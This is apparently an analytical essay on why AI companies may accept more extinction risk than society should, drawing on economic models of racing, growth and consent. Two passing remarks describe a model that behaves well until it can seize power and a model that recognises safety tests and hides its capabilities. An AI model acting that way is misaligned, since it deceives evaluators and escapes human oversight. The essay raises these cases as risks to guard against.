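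Developers can also be too cautious when they do not capture all the benefits of their work. A company that kept 2 per cent of the gains but paid for all the harm it caused would accept odds of harm only a fiftieth as high as society should. This may be a problem for ordinary accidents, where courts can make a company pay, but such caution cannot offset a loss the company would never have to pay for.

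Safety also has benefits that developers do not capture. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyses a market in which one company supplies a language model to competing firms that build products with it. Competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, but the supplier may invest too little because its customers do not pay it for the full benefit. Tsoy has in mind harms such as toxic output and misinformation, which customers can notice. Customers could not tell that a new model's chance of killing everyone was lower by one in a million, so they would be unlikely to pay extra for that reduction.

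### Accepting a risk of one's own death

The formula represents a founder or an engineer only by their shares. Katja Grace's example for AI Impacts, of a person who accepts a 1 per cent risk of extinction to protect her career, suggests how a real person could gamble with their own life for money, though this may be hard to believe.

A typical Anthropic employee would personally lose the equivalent of $10 million to $100 million from extinction, so a 1 per cent chance that a model causes it costs them the equivalent of $100,000 to $1 million. An employee who would forfeit $2 million in stock by refusing to work on the model would lose more by refusing than by accepting the risk. Their choice would be much like taking dangerous work for higher pay, except that it would also expose eight billion other people to the danger.

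Grace's other example involves a much smaller decision. A person can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000. She believes AI systems like this one are gradually taking power away from humanity and does not want this to happen, but her choice alone makes very little difference. If she values her life at $10 million, the $9,900 saving would outweigh any added risk of her own death below about 1 in 1,000, and hiring an AI lawyer once could not add nearly that much risk.

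But small risks add up, even though each release might look reasonable to the people who approved it. If companies made a thousand releases, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing extinction, the total risk would be about 9.5 per cent.

Grace adds that the catastrophe might come decades after the decisions that caused it. A 60-year-old executive would lose little from an extinction in 2070. In that case the comparison with climate change is quite close, because today's emitters will also escape most of the damage. If extinction would come within a few years of the decisions, developers have much more at stake than emitters do.

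Even then, the prospect of death may not stop developers. People have knowingly risked their lives for wealth, national victory, a cause or a scientific discovery, and most of them did not think they were likely to die.

### Rivals who would take the risk anyway

A developer who expects someone else to build the same system has even less reason to hold back. David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* considers an extreme case of this. Suppose that whichever of two developers deploys first creates a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would cost each of them D. Each developer's expected loss is 0.1D whether it deploys first or its rival does. The size of D therefore doesn't affect its decision, even if the catastrophe would end the world, and only the prize for deploying first matters.

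This reverses Barnett's argument. The danger fails to deter the developers because they share it, whereas a developer that could ruin only itself would have a reason to wait.

But the terms cancel only if the rival would deploy just as soon and just as dangerously. Suppose a developer could give both sides another year of safety research by holding back, and this would lower the risk from 10 to 8 per cent. Its expected loss would then fall by 0.02D, so a larger D would give it a stronger reason to wait. Tan acknowledges a more hopeful result for developers who have not yet started racing. Abraham, Kavner and Moon found in 2025 that both sides could stably choose caution if the loss from a catastrophe exceeded the advantage of being first.

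*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models three labs racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If all three labs followed a common rule on how much of their computing power to use for research, the transition would take 69 months and the risk would be 4.1 per cent.

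That rule would be best for the three labs themselves. It ignores what customers and the other eight billion people would gain or lose. Racing is therefore a mistake even from the labs' own point of view, and they make it although each stands to lose everything.

Gan attributes the mistake to two causes. First, each lab bears only part of the danger its speed creates, because the other two labs would also lose their businesses. Second, each lab wants to beat the others to commercial leadership. The contest for leadership accounts for 65 per cent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, averaged over the two orders in which Gan removes the causes. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, it accounts for 44 per cent.

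These percentages are only as reliable as the scenario behind them, which takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that the labs are racing, and sets the strength of the contest at whatever level would make them spend half their computing power on research. The model therefore can't be used to test whether they are racing.

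*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence on how people behave in such races. Participants often chose the faster, unsafe option in every version of the game, even when the private risk could reach 0.9. Nobody's life depended on the result, so real developers may well be more careful, but they also face greater commercial pressure. A company that delays a release for extra testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out.

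If the labs would all be better off slowing down together, we might expect them to lobby for a rule requiring it. Gan reports that in September 2026 six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to safety controls and audits. The accord does not limit how fast they develop AI, and it sets no penalties. This seems to support Barnett's view that the companies are content with their current pace, but only weakly, because a company might want a limit and still not ask for one that didn't bind its foreign rivals.

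In the same discussion as Barnett, Carl Shulman raised a similar worry about countries. If the United States slowed down alone, its lead over China would shrink, and it would have less time to spare for safety when AI became most dangerous. He thinks governments should restrain their own companies as part of an international agreement.

### Jones on growth and extinction

Developers take excessive risks only if they accept more than society should, so we need an estimate of how much that is. Barnett relies on Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, an earlier paper by the economist who estimated how much to spend on AI safety. A benevolent planner decides how long to run an AI that makes everyone's consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but also carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year. The planner should stop when:

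v(c) = g / δ

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts a year of life at about $250,000 and American consumption at about $40,000 per person, so v is about 6. Since g/δ is 10, the AI is worth running until v reaches 10. As people get richer, v rises because extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more.

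How soon the planner stops the AI depends on γ, the coefficient of risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, utility is logarithmic and v rises very slowly. The planner runs the AI for 40 years, until people consume 55 times as much as today, and accepts a total extinction risk of 33 per cent. If γ is 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 per cent and a total risk of 4 per cent. If γ is 3, the total risk is 2 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, g/δ is only 5 and the planner never starts, whatever γ is.

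In a second version of the model, the whole risk comes at once. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. The table gives the largest risk of extinction that the planner would accept to get AI:

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half as many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
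| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is above 1, there is a limit to how good consumption can make a person's life, and Americans are already fairly close to it. So if γ is 2, even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 7.1 per cent.

Longer lives have no such limit. With 1 per cent of people dying each year and Jones's discounting, a person can look forward to the equivalent of 50 years. Halving the death rate raises this to about 67 years. A 25 per cent chance of losing all 67 brings the average back to 50, so the planner would accept a risk of up to 25 per cent for the medical benefits alone.

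Barnett takes the model as evidence that labs do not face a coordination problem. But the model has only one decision-maker, who counts everyone's gains and everyone's deaths. Population size cancels out because everybody benefits from growth and everybody dies in an extinction. In the terms used above, s equals b by assumption. We can therefore use the model to work out how much risk society should accept, but not whether three competing companies would stop there.

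### Growiec and Prettner's lower limits

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the planner is much more cautious. With 30 per cent growth, a 3 per cent discount rate and risk aversion of 1.5, the limit is the 0.28 per cent mentioned at the start. (The paper's text gives 0.0028 per cent, but its table gives a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28 per cent.) With risk aversion of 2, the limit falls to about 1 in 87,000. With logarithmic utility, it is 45 per cent.

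The two lower limits depend on a questionable assumption about how much life is worth. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum a person needs to survive, and they treat life at that minimum as worth no more than death. Their results imply that they set today's consumption at about 47,000 times the minimum, which would mean that someone who consumes $47,000 a year could survive on $1 a year. At a risk aversion of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's work, where the figure reflects what people pay for safety.

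Using six in their formula, and leaving everything else the same, changes the limits a great deal:

| Risk aversion | Limit in the paper | Limit if a year of life is worth six years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.0012% | 7.8% |

The figures on the right seem more reasonable for people alive today, though they are higher than Jones's partly because growth is three times as fast. But they don't justify taking a 16 per cent risk, because both papers mainly compare building AI now with never building it. Jones notes that it may be better to wait until the risk is lower.

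The value of waiting can be estimated roughly from the number of people who die each year, about 60 million, or 0.7 per cent of everyone alive. If AI would end death as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would lose as many present lives, on average, as a 0.7 per cent risk of extinction. The delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by more than 0.7 percentage points, for example from 16 to 15 per cent. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, a reduction of more than 0.07 percentage points would be enough. If AI would end death but ten trillion future lives also counted fully, the reduction would need to be only about 6 in a million.

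### The probabilities that developers state

Some people who run AI companies have given estimates of the danger. Dario Amodei gave 10 to 25 per cent in a 2023 interview, according to *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025). Growiec and Prettner also list 10 to 20 per cent from Elon Musk and 5 to 50 per cent from Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. These people were not all answering the same question, and some may have included permanent disempowerment. They were also talking about AI in general, whereas a company decides on one model at a time.

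Amodei's range is well above the 1.9 to 4.9 per cent risk that Jones finds acceptable for growth alone when γ is 2 or 3. It is slightly below the 26.5 to 29 per cent he accepts if AI also halves the death rate. Someone with Amodei's beliefs could therefore think that building AI is better for present people than never building it, if it would greatly extend their lives. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, favours faster development largely because he expects benefits like these for billions of people alive today. But someone with Amodei's beliefs would find it much harder to justify going as fast as possible, since a year's delay would need to remove only a small part of a 25 per cent risk to be worthwhile.

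Greed does not explain much of the risk that developers take. Suppose a founder values a year of life at six years of their own consumption and has a γ of 2. They would accept an extinction risk of about 8 per cent to double their consumption, and no more than about 14 per cent for unlimited wealth. A founder who put the risk at 25 per cent, and whose only motive for building AI was money, should therefore want to stop unless they expected others to continue without them.

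Another possibility, suggested by Growiec and Prettner, is that the chief executives and political leaders who choose whether to deploy powerful AI are exceptionally willing to take existential risks, as their public statements and careers seem to show. If so, the decision would reflect their preferences rather than everyone else's. This is hard to check, but people who dislike risk are probably less likely to found an AI company. Jones finds that rich people should be less willing to gamble than poor ones because they have less to gain from extra consumption, but an exceptional tolerance for risk would work against this.

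### Altruism, reputation and mission

A developer who cares even slightly about other people may behave very differently from one who does not. Suppose a developer gives each dollar that others gain or lose a weight of a compared with a dollar of its own. The ratio s/b then becomes:

[s + a(1 − s)] / [b + a(1 − b)]

In the earlier example, s was 2 per cent, b was 1 in 10,000 and the ratio was 200. The ratio falls to 19 if a is 0.1 per cent, and to 3 if a is 1 per cent. The losses to others are so large that a little concern for them almost closes the gap.

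Most people's concern for strangers does not grow in proportion to the number of strangers. The person in Grace's example values humanity's future at less than ten times her career. If her career matters as much to her as her life, she values each stranger's life at about a billionth of her own. She would probably be horrified to hear this, and she might go to considerable trouble to help one stranger in front of her. AI Impacts similarly notes that people rarely give much of their wealth to poorer people who would benefit more from it.

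The risk to their reputation also gives developers a reason to be careful. Two crashes of the 737 MAX cost Boeing about $20 billion directly, and it lost further billions in cancelled orders. An AI company whose models did serious damage could suffer in the same way. Customers also have little use for a system that obviously misbehaves, so the market should weed out many dangerous models. The market gives much less protection against a model that behaves well until it can seize power, because that model would sell well and its maker would have an excellent reputation until then.

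Several AI companies say they exist to make AI safe or beneficial, and this could lead them to take less risk or more. DeepMind set out to build superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. Häggström describes how OpenAI's founders shared that ideal but distrusted DeepMind, and how distrust of OpenAI then led to Anthropic and xAI. Each founding team had an unselfish reason to enter the race, and the result was four companies instead of one.

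Starting an AI company to make the race safer can be sound reasoning if the newcomer really is safer than its rivals. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20 per cent if a careless company wins and 10 per cent if a careful one does. A careful company with an even chance of winning lowers the total risk to 15 per cent by taking part. But if its presence makes everyone hurry, so that the two risks rise to 28 and 18 per cent, the total becomes 23 per cent, which is higher than if it had stayed out. Most founders would find it hard to judge impartially which effect their own company would have.

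### Whether ignorance is the real problem

Häggström argues that AI leaders know about the danger. In 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". That year he, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a public statement about the risk of extinction. Häggström suggests that they carry on because they expect others to build AI if they do not, trust their own company more than its rivals, are overconfident about solving the technical problems, and face short-term commercial pressure.

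This answers a cruder claim than Barnett's. A person can know that extinction is possible and still have no idea whether the chance is 1 or 25 per cent, and Barnett would count that as ignorance. He is surely right that better knowledge would help. Someone who learned that the next model had a 50 per cent chance of killing them would be unlikely to release it.

But ignorance is partly a result of the gap, because finding out about a danger costs money. Suppose an extra year of testing would lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000. That reduction would be worth $150 million to Anthropic and $8.3 trillion to the people alive today. A company that looked only at its own losses would refuse to pay $1 billion for the testing, so it wouldn't learn what the tests might have found.

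Ignorance also becomes more dangerous as the number of developers grows. Suppose ten companies each assess a system that is too dangerous to release, and each has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one will release it. This could happen even if every company cared about the whole world as much as about itself, so closing the gap would not be enough to prevent it.

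### Imposing a risk without consent

Häggström asks the reader to imagine sitting in a taxi with two close relatives when a bridge starts to open in front of them. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. The driver would die in the crash too, but that does not give him the right to jump without asking.

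He thinks AI developers are in a worse position than the driver. The driver asks permission and knows the odds, while the developers have asked hardly any of the eight billion people they might kill, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk. But AI could bring enormous benefits, whereas five minutes is worth very little. Passengers might well agree to a 1 per cent risk if they were on the way to hospital with a dying child.

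It is unclear what consent would mean for a technology that affects everybody. In medicine, each patient can refuse treatment. If every person could veto AI, a single objection would stop it, and the same rule would have stopped most of the technology that made people rich. Häggström concedes this and asks instead for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand.

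The objection that developers impose risks without consent would remain even if the gap disappeared. A developer whose share of the losses matched its share of the gains would take only risks that were worthwhile on average for the world. But it would still be deciding for everyone else, including people who are more cautious or expect to gain less. Seeking consent through a vote also has a practical advantage over correcting developers' incentives, because voters would consider the value of their own lives without anyone having to estimate it.

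Häggström leaves open how much risk is acceptable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would tolerate a 2 per cent chance of extinction from continued AI development, partly because AI might protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model. If every release carried a 2 per cent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them. He argues that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release anything. In his view, their present safety tests cannot show this, partly because a capable model might recognise a test and hide what it can do.
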